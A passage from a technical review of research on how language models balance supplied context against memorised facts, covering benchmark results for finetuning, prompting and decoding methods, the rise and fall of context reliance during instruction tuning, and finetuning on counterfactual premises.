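| 32B base | 77.3 | 79.2 | 77.2 | 66.7 | 69.2 | 66.9 |
| 32B instruct | 81.4 | 71.6 | 81.4 | 59.9 | 64.9 | 59.9 |

On clean passages, finetuning cost the instruction-tuned models 19.1, 16.6 and 9.8 points, from smallest to largest, while the base models gained 22.1, 5.0 and 1.9. GPT-2 XL and Pythia, also base models, gained 3.9 and 1.3. The average change across all eight models is a loss of 1.4 points, which would make finetuning appear to have very little effect.

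Only the 32B instruction-tuned model gained on conflicting inputs (5 points) while losing on clean ones (9.8 points). The two smaller instruction-tuned models lost on both, and every base model gained on both.

Much of the 1.5B base model's gain from finetuning probably came from learning what the task was. A new prompt alone raised its score from 44.0 to 63.9, nearly as much as finetuning did, so the model could already read most of these passages.

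The losses are harder to explain. After finetuning on the same mixture, the instruction-tuned versions scored 15.1, 17.1 and 7.6 points below the base versions on clean passages. If the losses came from finetuning overwriting what the models had learned from instruction tuning, the two versions of each model should have ended up with similar scores. The gap could come from a mismatch between the format of the training examples and the chat format used in testing, since the researchers tested the base models without a chat format. The scores neither confirm this explanation nor rule it out.

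A developer who can choose the starting model does better to finetune the 32B base model than the 32B instruction-tuned version. The finetuned base model scores 9.3 points higher than the unmodified instruction-tuned model on conflicting passages and only 2.2 points lower on clean ones. CUB does not test whether it would still be a usable chatbot.

### Where the lost answers went

Hagström and colleagues also report how often a model's answer matches the dataset's correct one, which for conflicting NQ passages is the answer that stood in the passage before the alteration. For the 7B instruction-tuned model, finetuning lowered that rate from 19.8% to 8.1%, while the rate for the altered answer fell from 65.0% to 52.7%. More of the model's answers now matched neither, so it was not going back to its memory.

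The two rates can overlap because two dates in the same month may begin with the same token. Whatever the overlap, at most 35% of answers matched neither date before finetuning, and at least 39% matched neither afterwards.

Some of these could be real misreadings and others correct answers in a different form. For the question "where's the tv show the crossing filmed?", the passage gives the location as "British Columbia, Canada", and only an answer beginning with "British" earns the point. A finetuned model that replied "Canada" or "in British Columbia" would score zero, though few users would object to either answer.

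The results on irrelevant passages hint that the form of the answers may affect the score. Finetuning raised the 7B instruction-tuned model's score on these passages from 31.0 to 48.1 but lowered its accuracy on the same inputs from 47.1% to 35.3%. A model that began every answer with "The" would be perfectly consistent and almost never correct, so a partial shift toward uniform openings would raise the score and lower accuracy. For the 7B base model, both numbers rose, as they should if it had simply become better at ignoring distractors.

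The instruction-tuned model's accuracy may also have fallen because it forgot some facts or ignored supposedly irrelevant passages that held the answer. The same finetuned model scored 100 on clean CounterFact inputs and 96.4 on clean DRUID ones, so it had no general trouble producing the right first token. But those tasks leave little room for the form of the answer to change, since one asks for the next word of a sentence and the other for one of three words. Checking whether the full answers contain the correct one, as Zhou and colleagues did, would help show how much of the 16.6-point loss is real.

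A second, continuous score adds something here. It measures how far the context moves the probability of a token *t*. When the context raises that probability, the score is

$$\text{CCU}(t)=\frac{P(t\mid q,c)-P(t\mid q)}{1-P(t\mid q)}$$

Finetuned instruction-tuned models did especially badly on it. Hagström and colleagues suggest that finetuning raised the probability of the context's answer even without the context, which left less room for improvement. But the formula already divides by the largest possible improvement. Suppose the answer's probability is 0.1 without the context and 0.9 with it, which gives a score of 0.89. If the probability without the context rises to 0.5, the score drops only to 0.80, whereas if the probability with the context falls to 0.6, the score drops to 0.56.

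Lower confidence in the context's answer seems the likelier cause. In the White Stripes example with Bristol as the false answer, the probability of the right first token was 99% with the default and 58% after finetuning.

### Why the gains on CounterFact are so large

| Model | Conflicting: default | Conflicting: finetuned | Conflicting: chosen prompt | Irrelevant: default | Irrelevant: finetuned | Irrelevant: chosen prompt |
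|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B base | 53.1 | 90.3 | 97.2 | 80.0 | 85.7 | 82.2 |
| 1.5B instruct | 31.7 | 93.2 | 94.2 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 76.1 |
| 7B base | 36.0 | 47.4 | 97.8 | 79.0 | 85.0 | 81.3 |
| 7B instruct | 25.9 | 62.3 | 98.6 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 35.3 |
| 32B base | 77.6 | 88.4 | 100.0 | 77.2 | 81.9 | 80.7 |
| 32B instruct | 4.9 | 18.0 | 95.3 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 69.1 |

The default CounterFact prompt doesn't tell models whether to trust the fact they are given. Base models get only the fact and the unfinished sentence, while instruction-tuned Qwen models also get the instruction "Complete the following sentence. Only answer with the next word". The default NQ prompt is much better because it asks for an answer based on the context and includes two worked examples. Its baseline therefore already contains what other studies would count as the treatment.

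With the chosen prompts, all 11 models scored at least 92.8 on conflicting CounterFact inputs. GPT-4.1 mini's score rose from 2.6 to 100. Only the prompt's wording had changed, so the model was already able to read the sentence. On conflicting NQ passages, where the default prompt already worked well, the chosen prompts changed the scores of five of the six Qwen models by less than three points.

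Hagström and colleagues acknowledge that a better default might have eliminated the gains from other methods, and they ask whether some methods only repair poor prompting. On this evidence, some methods probably do only that on CounterFact. Hagström's doctoral thesis, *Representations, Retrieval, and Evaluation in Knowledge-Intensive Natural Language Processing*, which includes this line of work, concludes more broadly that findings from synthetic tests may not carry over to real use.

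The paper also overstates how uniform the gains are. It reports that finetuning, prompting and one of the other methods all bring models close to a perfect score on these conflicts. That holds for prompting, but finetuning left the 7B base model at 47.4 and the 32B instruction-tuned model at 18.0, even though the training data included conflicts of this kind.

The larger model may follow conflicting contexts less often partly because it has learned the facts better. Across models, higher confidence without a context went with following a conflicting one less often (a rank correlation of −0.44). The researchers suggest that one bare sentence is too little to override a fact that a large model has learned well.

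On irrelevant contexts, the better prompts lowered the scores of all three instruction-tuned Qwen models by between 10 and 49 points, while slightly raising those of the base versions. Finetuning changed these scores by at most six points in either direction.

### Choosing among the prompts

In 6 of the 33 combinations of model and dataset, including the 32B instruction-tuned model on NQ, the chosen prompt was the default. That model's score of 81.4 in both columns is therefore the same measurement reported twice. The match shows that no other candidate prompt did better on the validation examples, but it doesn't show how the rejected prompts would have performed on clean passages.

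The validation sets were also small, with 66 examples of each context type. At that size, a score near 50% has a standard error of about six points, so one of the twelve prompts could easily score highest by chance.

That may be what happened with GPT-4.1 mini. On NQ, its chosen prompt lowered the clean score from 80.2 to 76.7 and the conflicting score from 54.7 to 47.0. On DRUID, the clean score fell from 96.6 to 82.9. GPT-4.1 lost 3.5 points on clean NQ passages and 5 on conflicting ones. Prompting therefore preserved clean scores less well for the two OpenAI models than for Qwen, although a developer with a larger validation set would probably have kept the default prompt.

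Command A relied too much on its context, the opposite problem to most of the others. With the default prompt, it followed every conflicting CounterFact sentence, but it repeated its own answer only 4.1% of the time when the sentence was irrelevant. A new prompt made it less dependent on its context, raising that figure to 48.4% but lowering its score on conflicting sentences by about seven points.

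### The other five methods

CUB tests five further methods. The multi-agent method uses one model in several roles to judge whether the context is relevant, answer the question, and then check the answer and revise it if needed. PH3 switches off some attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between tokens, with one setting that favours context and another that favours memory. COIECD and ACD don't change the model's weights. They combine its output probabilities with and without the context. COIECD is designed to resolve conflicts in favour of the context, and ACD to limit the effect of irrelevant text.

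These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Method | CounterFact, conflicting | CounterFact, irrelevant | NQ, clean | NQ, conflicting | NQ, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 25.9 | 84.5 | 76.2 | 65.0 | 31.0 |
| Multi-agent | 11.6 | 100.0 | 66.1 | 52.2 | 73.3 |
| PH3, context | 84.0 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 64.4 | 26.9 |
| PH3, memory | 27.6 | 82.8 | 76.4 | 66.1 | 30.9 |
| COIECD | 9.1 | 90.6 | 76.2 | 60.1 | 40.8 |
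| ACD | 11.5 | 96.9 | 76.3 | 62.1 | 44.6 |

None of them improved performance on both conflicting and irrelevant inputs in either dataset, and neither finetuning nor prompting did so for this model. Hagström and colleagues interpret this as a fundamental trade-off between using relevant contexts and resisting irrelevant ones.

The 7B *base* model is a counterexample, at least on these two datasets. Finetuning and the chosen prompts each raised its score on all three context types in both CounterFact and NQ. Prompting scored far higher on CounterFact's conflicting contexts (97.8 against 47.4), and finetuning scored higher on all three context types in NQ.

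The multi-agent method failed on conflicts because models often labeled false context irrelevant on the grounds that it was wrong. The 7B instruction-tuned model labeled false CounterFact sentences relevant to the question only 11% of the time, even though it was instructed not to judge factual accuracy.

### Fact-checking, where the pattern reverses

On DRUID, finetuning helped two of the three instruction-tuned models on clean inputs and hurt all three badly on conflicting ones. The table leaves out irrelevant contexts because the test set has only 17 of them.

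| Model | Clean: default | Clean: finetuned | Conflicting: default | Conflicting: finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B base | 84.7 | 79.7 | 11.6 | 18.5 |
| 1.5B instruct | 47.3 | 72.0 | 70.3 | 14.5 |
| 7B base | 91.8 | 86.4 | 23.6 | 1.8 |
| 7B instruct | 87.8 | 96.4 | 57.1 | 13.2 |
| 32B base | 98.2 | 98.0 | 19.8 | 9.7 |
| 32B instruct | 97.9 | 96.4 | 43.2 | 20.8 |

This dataset labels relevant evidence "conflicting" whenever its stance differs from the fact-checkers' verdict, even if the evidence is too thin to settle the claim. About 84% of the conflicting examples have such thin evidence, and the answer scored as correct for them is "None". The test therefore mostly measures whether a model abstains, and only to a small extent how it handles evidence that contradicts its memory.

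A model that never answered "None" could score at most about 16. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 57.1 with the default, so it must have correctly abstained on at least 41% of these inputs. After finetuning, it correctly abstained on at most 13%, but its agreement with the fact-checkers' verdict on the same inputs rose from 28.3% to 65.0%. A benchmark that scores answers by whether they are true, as ClashEval does, would have shown a large improvement.

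Fewer abstentions would also explain the better clean score. The right answer on a clean DRUID input is always "True" or "False", so answering "None" less often can only raise the score. The 1.5B instruction-tuned model, which started with the lowest clean score, gained the most.

Some of the agreement with fact-checkers does not reflect knowledge, because most of the claims are false. A program that always answered "False" would score about 81 on clean inputs and 1 on conflicting ones, and it would agree with the fact-checkers' verdict on 74% of the conflicting inputs. The corresponding figures for finetuned Pythia were 81.5, 1.4 and 74.4%, so it had almost certainly stopped using the evidence. That explanation does not fit the finetuned 7B instruction-tuned model, which scored 96.4 on clean inputs.

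The highest conflict score on DRUID came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with PH3 set to favour memory. It scored 81.4 on conflicting inputs and 3.1 on clean ones, about what a model would get by answering "None" to nearly everything.

Finetuning probably reduced abstentions because CUB's version of the training mixture rewards the model for giving its remembered answer when the context is irrelevant. Li and colleagues count a context as relevant only if it entails an answer, so insufficient evidence looks much like an irrelevant context. In one example, the claim is that the HPV vaccine increases the risk of cervical cancer, and the evidence discusses how soon vaccination might eliminate the disease in richer and poorer areas. With the default, the model answered "False" and gave "None" a probability of 25%. After finetuning, it still answered "False", but the probability of "None" fell to almost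 zero. "False" is correct and is the kind of answer the training rewarded, but it scores zero on DRUID because the evidence does not establish it.

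## Training runs that track reliance on context step by step

CUB scored each model once before finetuning and once after, so it cannot show when a gain or a loss appeared. Goyal and colleagues instead tested models every 50 steps during ordinary instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into one that follows requests. Context reliance rose early and then fell, while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. The researchers call this pattern *context-parametric inversion*. A developer who watched only the benchmarks would keep training past the point where the model followed its documents best.

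Goyal and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, with the subtitle "Why Instruction Finetuning May Not Actually Improve Context Reliance". For one of the conference's workshops, they used the stronger subtitle "Why Instruction Finetuning Can Worsen Context Reliance". The milder subtitle better fits the main example in the October 2024 preprint. As Llama 2 7B was finetuned on the TULU dataset, its context reliance rose from about 30% to about 60%, then fell to about 35%, still slightly above the base model's.

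### The runs and the three tests

Goyal and colleagues finetuned the base models Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B for up to two epochs (passes through the data) on TULU, Alpaca or UltraChat, three widely used collections of requests and responses. Most runs used LoRA, but training every weight of Llama 2 on TULU produced the same rise and fall, so LoRA does not explain it.

To track ordinary progress, they averaged scores on four benchmarks: GSM8k (mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) and SQuAD. The SQuAD questions are clean inputs, since each comes with a true passage that contains the answer.

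To track context reliance, they used three kinds of conflict.

| Test | Example | Context's answer | Remembered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Leonardo da Vinci's life story under the name Enrico Fermi. Who made the Mona Lisa? | Enrico Fermi | Leonardo da Vinci |
| World facts | An earthquake in 2030 destroys Kabul, and the government moves to Herat. What is the capital of Afghanistan? | Herat | Kabul |
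| Quotations | End this quotation with the word "heavy": "Absence makes the heart grow" | heavy | fonder |

ChatGPT wrote the passages for the 400 world-fact questions. In earlier tests of this kind, the answer usually came at the start of the passage, so the researchers had ChatGPT vary the answer's position. The quotations come from an existing benchmark and involve no document. They test whether an instruction can override a phrase the model has memorised.

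Some of the passages are flawed. One describes an earthquake in 2030, but its question is about the present, so a model may answer "Kabul" because of that mismatch. Another is meant to establish that Iraq invaded Qatar in 1990, but it begins by mentioning Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Goyal and colleagues criticise entity swaps for leaving this kind of trace of the original fact. Flaws like these probably lower the scores, but the questions were the same at every checkpoint, so the flaws are very unlikely to have made the scores rise and then fall.

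### What rose and what fell

During the TULU run, Llama 2's context reliance rose from 40% to almost 90% on the world facts and from 40% to 70% on the quotations, then declined on both. The other models and datasets showed the same pattern.

Overfitting is an unlikely cause, because performance on the quotations peaked well before the end of the first epoch, when the model had not yet seen any example twice. The decline also doesn't look like ordinary forgetting, in which a model gets steadily worse at tasks its new training leaves out. The model first got better at following its context, and its benchmark scores kept improving after that skill started to decline.

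SQuAD is one of those benchmarks, so the model was getting better at reading passages that agreed with its memory while getting worse at following passages that didn't. This is the reverse of the tradeoff in which a model gains on conflicting inputs and loses on clean ones. A rising reading comprehension score is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow a document that contradicts its memory.

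Plain instructions in the prompt did not prevent the decline. Goyal and colleagues repeated their tests of Llama 2 finetuned on TULU with the added instruction "Answer the question based on the input context only", and context reliance fell in much the same way. Telling the model that it was answering a reading comprehension question did not help either. They do not report trying counterfactual demonstrations or the narrator Bob, which had worked best for Zhou and colleagues, so a stronger prompt might have done better.

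### Which examples cause the fall

The researchers tested three explanations by removing different examples from the training data. They finetuned Llama 2 on Alpaca for these experiments and then repeated the last one on SQuAD.

| Training data | Context reliance after the early rise |
|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | Falls |
| Alpaca without examples that name countries or capitals | Falls |
| Only the Alpaca examples that include a context | Falls |
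| Alpaca without the 25% easiest to answer with no context | Barely falls |
| All of SQuAD | Falls |
| SQuAD without the 25% easiest to answer with no context | Does not fall |

The shift towards memory extends to facts that were not in the finetuning data. The first explanation for the shift was that finetuning had taught the model the facts that the test passages contradict, so a model that had just practised "Paris" might resist a passage that makes Lyon the capital of France. But removing the examples that mention countries or their capitals, about 5% of Alpaca, did not prevent the fall on a test about capitals.

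Reliance on context fell even when the researchers kept only the roughly 30% of Alpaca examples that have a context. So the second explanation, that most Alpaca examples have no context and can only teach the model to answer from memory, can't fully account for the drop. More surprisingly, training on SQuAD also made the model less likely to follow passages that contradict its memory, even though every SQuAD answer appears word for word in the passage.

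The third explanation was that a model does not learn to use context from examples it can answer without it. Given a summary of Lionel Messi's career and asked which country he plays for, a model can answer correctly without using the summary. Goyal and colleagues call such examples *non-context-critical*. A *context-critical* example would be a table of scores and a request to rank the players.

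Some examples are partly redundant in a less obvious way. Suppose the context names a country and the task is to list its five top goalscorers. During finetuning, the model predicts each token of the response given the correct earlier tokens. After the first player's name, it can infer the country from that name and continue from memory.

To find redundant examples, the researchers removed the context from each one and measured the probability the model assigned to the correct response. They then discarded the 25% of examples with the highest probabilities. This was the only change that stopped or nearly stopped the fall.

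They do not report the natural comparison, a run with a random 25% of the data removed. But a smaller dataset alone is unlikely to explain the result, because context reliance still fell in the context-only run, which discarded about 70% of Alpaca.

The model trained on filtered Alpaca scored lower on the standard benchmarks than the one trained on all of it. The filter also requires a dataset that stores the context separately from the request, and many instruction datasets do not.

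### Why the pull reverses

Goyal and colleagues explain the rise and fall using a transformer with only one layer and one attention head. Its input is three tokens, [context, subject, relation], such as [Bangkok, Thailand, capital]. In training, the correct answer is always the context token. Attention determines how much each token contributes to the model's prediction.

A simplified version shows the idea. Ignore the relation token, and let *a* be the share of attention on the context, with the rest on the subject. Let *v*_c and *v*_s measure how strongly the context and the subject favour the right answer over one wrong alternative. The model's score for the right answer, and the probability *p* it gives that answer, are

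$$z = a\,v_c + (1-a)\,v_s, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training changes *a* in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single example, the pull towards the context is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (1-p)\,(v_c - v_s)$$

An example pulls hard when the model is still unsure of the answer and one token predicts it much better than the other.

Suppose one training example has a context saying that a stranger called Emmy plays the violin, and another is [Bangkok, Thailand, capital]. The model has memorised nothing about Emmy, so *v*_s is 0 in the first example. It already associates Thailand with Bangkok, so we set *v*_s to 8 in the second. We set *v*_c to 3 in both. These numbers are invented, but they follow the proof's assumption that a memorised subject predicts the answer better than the context does.

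| Attention on context | Emmy: probability of right answer | Emmy: pull | Thailand: probability of right answer | Thailand: pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | +0.55 | 99.6% | −0.02 |
| 95% | 95% | +0.16 | 96% | −0.19 |

At first, the model answers the Thailand example correctly, so that example has little effect on training, while the Emmy example pushes attention towards the context. As attention shifts, the model becomes more confident about Emmy, and that example's push weakens. The model also becomes slightly less confident about Thailand, because it now gives less attention to the stronger clue. By 95%, the Thailand example's push away from the context is stronger than the Emmy example's push towards it.

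When the model is tested on [Chiang Mai, Thailand, capital], the context favours Chiang Mai by 3 and the subject favours Bangkok by 8. The probability of "Chiang Mai" is 8% when half of the attention is on the context and 92% when 95% of it is. If attention to the context then falls to 80%, the probability drops to 69%. The same drop in attention makes the model a little more accurate on the clean Thailand example, so context reliance can fall while performance on clean inputs improves.

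### What the proof establishes

The simplified version also doesn't fully explain why attention falls back. If training can change only *a*, small steps would bring it to the point where the two pulls balance, at about 93%, and it would stay there. Attention would fall back only if training overshot that point or something else changed.

In their main proof, Goyal and colleagues hold fixed the weights that determine what each token predicts and train only those that control attention. They assume that the model starts with equal attention on context and subject, and that the data contain at least as many context-critical examples as redundant ones. Under these and some further assumptions, they prove that for *some* learning rate (the size of each training step), the first step moves attention towards the context and the second moves it back. They show that such a learning rate exists by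 making the first step large enough.

The proof, which covers two updates of a one-layer model, shows that redundant examples can reverse the direction of training even though the context gives the correct answer in every one of them. It leaves open whether a reversal happens at the learning rates developers use, and how far reliance would fall.

Two further results in the preprint make the theory somewhat more realistic. The first is that adding examples with no context, such as [Thailand, capital], increases the pull towards the subject and leaves the pull towards the context unchanged. The second allows the remaining weights to change, so a training step on the Emmy example also teaches the model to associate Emmy with the violin. If *v*_s for Emmy rose from 0 to 3, her example would no longer pull the model towards the context and would be as redundant as the Thailand example.

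This second result seems a more natural explanation for a slow decline than one oversized step, though the researchers prove it only for the first update. The filtering experiments are weak evidence against it, because a model trained on filtered Alpaca can also memorise its training examples, yet its context reliance barely fell. Perhaps one or two passes through the data were too few for memorisation to matter.

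In Llama 2, average attention to the context also rose and then fell during finetuning on Alpaca. Goyal and colleagues treat this as consistent with their theory but make no causal claim. Information from the context spreads to other tokens as it passes through the layers of a deep network, so attention to the context tokens is only a rough measure of how much the model uses the context.

### False examples and their price

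The theory suggests adding counterfactual examples like the Chiang Mai one to the training data as a remedy. In such examples, the subject favours the wrong answer, so a model that relies on it does badly. With the invented numbers above and 95% of attention on the context, the Chiang Mai example pulls the model towards the context with a strength of 0.87, more than four times as hard as the clean Thailand example pulls it away. A few counterfactual examples could therefore outweigh many redundant ones.

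Goyal and colleagues added passages from Natural Questions to two of the instruction datasets, after the passages had been altered with Longpre and colleagues' entity swaps.

| | Alpaca plus 10% | TULU plus 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Clear improvement | Minimal improvement, and the decline continues |
| Quotations | No improvement | No improvement |
| SQuAD accuracy | Falls from 76% to 62% | No significant change |

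The gain did not extend far beyond the kind of example added. The model improved on the altered biographies, which resemble entity-swapped passages, but not on the quotations. It had apparently learned to follow a certain kind of false passage without becoming more likely to disregard what it had memorized when instructed to.

However, accuracy fell by 14 points on SQuAD, an ordinary reading task whose passages were true and contained the answer. CUB's instruction-tuned models lost about as much on clean Wikipedia passages, with a smaller share of counterfactual examples in the training mixture. Goyal and colleagues attribute the SQuAD drop to counterfactual training, which discourages answers that agree with the facts, while SQuAD's contexts support such answers. If so, the model had partly learned to avoid the answer it remembered, a crude habit that a test made up only of conflicts cannot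 detect.

That explanation is plausible but untested. The preprint does not show what the model answered instead, so some of the lost points could come from changes in the form of its answers. The preprint also lacks a run with the same Natural Questions passages added unaltered. If such a run had also lost 14 points, the false answers could not have caused the loss.

The two columns also don't show that a share of false examples between 1% and 10% would avoid the loss. They differ in the instruction dataset as well as in that share, and the 1% share avoided the loss but produced almost no gain. Several groups have since designed mixtures to get the gain without the loss.

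The researchers also tried training only the *query* and *key* weights, which determine how strongly each token attends to the others. Other weights, including the *value* weights, play a larger part in storing facts, so this restriction should let the model shift its attention without memorising the finetuning data. It improved context reliance on the world facts but not on the biographies or the quotations, and it can also lower scores on the standard benchmarks.

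### A loss with no conflict at all

Instruction tuning can also weaken a model's use of text that doesn't conflict with what it already knows. In *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park inside a long stretch of unrelated text and asked models to retrieve it. They compared the base and official instruction-tuned versions of eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Most models missed more of the sentence's keywords after instruction tuning.

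The chat models still had the ability. They normally receive their input in a template that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. When Wang and colleagues removed the template, the error rates dropped, in some cases below those of the base models. Some of the differences were small. The chat version of Llama 2 13B found 92.1% of the keywords with the template and 95.8% without it, and the 7B version found 99.2% and 99.8%.

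With the template, the models paid less attention to the user's text. Wang and colleagues suggest that training examples answerable without the user's text teach a model to discount it, which is close to Goyal and colleagues' explanation. They found that few examples in common instruction datasets depend on the context. When they forced the 13B model to attend more to the user's text, its score on the hidden-sentence test rose to 93.8%, but its score on DROP, a test that combines reading with arithmetic, fell from 46.2% to 45.8%.

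Adding a special marker to the training requests that depended on context, then using the same marker when testing the finished model, worked better. The model did better on tasks that need the context and about as well as before on general ones.

### Base and instruction-tuned versions of newer models

Llama 2 came out in 2023, and developers now use much longer and more varied training after pretraining. Du and colleagues (July 2026) tested six models from each of three newer families, Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The models had between 1 and 30 billion parameters, and half were base models and half instruction-tuned.

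They started with 3,462 facts and stated a false alternative to each in all 19 of their styles, which made 65,778 statements. After each statement, they asked the model two questions, such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "Is London the capital of France?" They counted the model as following the statement only if it answered no to the first and yes to the second, and as relying on memory if it answered yes and then no. Asking both questions matters because some models tend to say no whatever the question.

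They excluded any fact that a model did not already know, and they dropped two models that knew less than 10% of the facts. They then computed the *context-following rate*, which is the share of answers that followed the statement among those that followed either the statement or the model's memory.

Base models generally followed false statements at least as often as their instruction-tuned versions did. The gap was particularly large for Llama 3 3B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and largest for statements that varied how certain the speaker sounded. Du and colleagues found a clear exception in Qwen3 8B, whose instruction-tuned version followed the false statements about 18 points more often than the base model. Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models tended to follow the statements less, while the rate for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models mostly stayed high at every size.

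This only partly agrees with Goyal and colleagues. Their Llama 2 ended instruction tuning with slightly more context reliance than it started with, while most of the newer models ended with the same or less. Du and colleagues tested only finished models, so they could not see whether reliance had first risen. The official instruction-tuned versions have usually also been trained on human preferences or automatic rewards, and any of those stages could have caused the difference.

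Their explanation does not fit their result very well. They suggest that instruction tuning rewards a model for attending to instructions and examples in its context, so we would expect the model to follow its context more after tuning.

The inputs also differ from a search assistant's in that they are one-line assertions with no instruction to trust them, and it is sensible for a model not to take a reported belief as fact. *Rewired or Gated?* compared one-line false facts with coherent false passages, and the table gives the percentage of answers that followed the context.

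| Model | One line: base | One line: instruction-tuned | Passage: base | Passage: instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

In the one-line version, the prompt was the false sentence followed by its own beginning: "The official language of Afghanistan is French. The official language of Afghanistan is". A base model can score by repeating the text, so part of the 40-to-50-point drop may reflect a weaker tendency to repeat text. On the passages, which are closer to what a retrieval system supplies, Qwen lost 12 points and the other two models lost less than three.

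The study used no chat template, even for the instruction-tuned models. The missing template may explain the failures to find a hidden sentence, but it cannot explain this drop.

The researchers also looked for the attention heads that determine whether the model relies on context or memory. Largely the same heads mattered before and after instruction tuning, but after tuning their influence had shifted towards memory. Suppressing the five heads that most promoted use of the context lowered Gemma's context reliance by 83 points in the base model and 34 in the instruction-tuned one, while suppressing five random heads barely changed it.

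Training can shift the same balance towards the context. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) traces the gains from finetuning on conflicts largely to mechanisms the model already had. In its run with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, context reliance had reached about 90% of its final level by step 160 of 800. If training mostly reweights existing mechanisms, that would help explain why a short run, or a small share of false examples, can change a model's behaviour so much.

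### A second run tracked step by step

*Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein, 2026) repeats the step-by-step approach with a newer model and newer data. The researchers finetuned Llama 3.2 1B on the instruction data for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and then applied DPO. One of their test sets was Goyal and colleagues' conflict data.

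They did not see a comparable fall. On that test and another set of false passages, the model gave the context's answer about 80% to 90% of the time throughout both stages. They saved a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps, about as long as Goyal and colleagues' entire two-epoch run on Alpaca, so they could have missed an early peak, but not a fall to 35%. The model's small size may have helped, since a 1-billion-parameter model stores fewer facts and some of the false passages may not contradict any of them. Still, the result suggests that instruction tuning does not inevitably cause the severe decline seen in Llama 2.

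A model's average score can stay steady while the model changes which contexts it follows. At each checkpoint, Wangsajaya and colleagues measured how well a property of the context, such as its length, predicted whether the model would follow it. During supervised finetuning, the model increasingly favoured contexts that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. Its accuracy did not improve, so the researchers regard this preference as a shortcut that replaces judging relevance. A long or awkwardly written document could therefore lose influence without any change in the average.

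DPO brought these preferences back to roughly where they had been before finetuning. In Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on different preference data, DPO instead strengthened the preference for contexts worded like the question. The preferred examples in that data were more similar to the question than the rejected ones by 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.008 in the smaller model's data. The researchers therefore recommend balancing properties like this similarity between the preferred and rejected examples, although the pattern was less consistent on DRUID, the fact-checking dataset.

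## Finetuning on counterfactual questions

In most of the tests so far, the context states the answer, so a model can answer correctly by repeating it. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025, revised 2026) set a harder task, with questions such as "If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To reach the correct answer, Italy, a model has to apply the false premise and also use a fact the premise doesn't mention, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. A model that relies only on its training answers "France".

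Under the same premise, the correct answer to "Which country is Big Ben in?" is still the United Kingdom, but a model that has learned to defer to every premise might say "Italy". Finetuning therefore has to teach the model to set aside one remembered fact and keep using the others. Yamin and colleagues found that simple finetuning often fails to do this.

### Four kinds of premise

The researchers tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about cause and effect. In each prompt, they told the model to assume that one event causes another, then asked a yes-or-no question about that pair of events or a different one. The premises in the table come from the researchers' examples, and the questions are illustrations.

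| The premise | Assume that | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces what the model knows | Obesity causes bad heart health | Does overeating cause bad heart health? | Yes |
| Adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does a monsoon cause Timmy to eat vegetables? | Yes |
| Contradicts what the model knows | Cancer causes longer life | Does smoking cause longer life? | Yes |
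| Is irrelevant | Cancer causes longer life | Does heavy rain cause drought? | No |

In the third row, the model has to combine something it remembers (smoking causes cancer) with something it knows to be false.

Yamin and colleagues compared a direct prompt, a prompt that asks the model to think step by step, and finetuning on 160 examples. The direct prompt ends with "Feel free to extrapolate beyond the given context", which the step-by-step prompt omits. These questions need facts from outside the context, so any gap between the two prompts may not be due to reasoning alone.

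When the premise contradicted a fact GPT-4o had learned in training, the model scored close to 50% with step-by-step reasoning, no better than guessing, and its answers switched between the learned fact and the premise. Finetuning raised accuracy to about 75%. When the premise added information, the finetuned model reached about 85%. The researchers regard added information as a milder form of conflict, since a model presumably has a weak expectation, for example, that rain does not make children eat vegetables.

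GPT-4o got only about 65% of the questions with irrelevant premises right with the direct prompt and 75% with the step-by-step one, though these questions should be easy because the model can ignore the premise. Finetuning raised accuracy to about 90%. The low starting point fits a 2024 result that Jeripity Venkata cites, in which six models abandoned their remembered answer more than 60% of the time when given a passage, whether or not it was relevant.

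Models newer than GPT-4o (2024), such as GPT-5.5, accepted almost every false sentence in Jeripity Venkata's test, but working out the consequences of a false premise still seems harder than accepting it. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave six models 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. GPT-5.5 did best, with 64.6 out of 100, and one recurring fault was drift from the premise. Half of the score measures whether the answer explicitly supports each causal link, and the other half comes from a rubric covering matters such as mechanisms and uncertainty, so a model could hold to the premise throughout and still lose many points.

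### Why GPT-4o gained and Llama lost

The same kind of finetuning that helped GPT-4o made Llama 3.1 8B less accurate on irrelevant premises. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the difference in size may be responsible, but their experiment can't show whether it is, because the two training runs also differed in other ways.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | 3 | 5 |
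| Learning rate | Twice the service's default | 0.0001 |
| Reported method | OpenAI's finetuning service, one example per update | LoRA, rank 8 |

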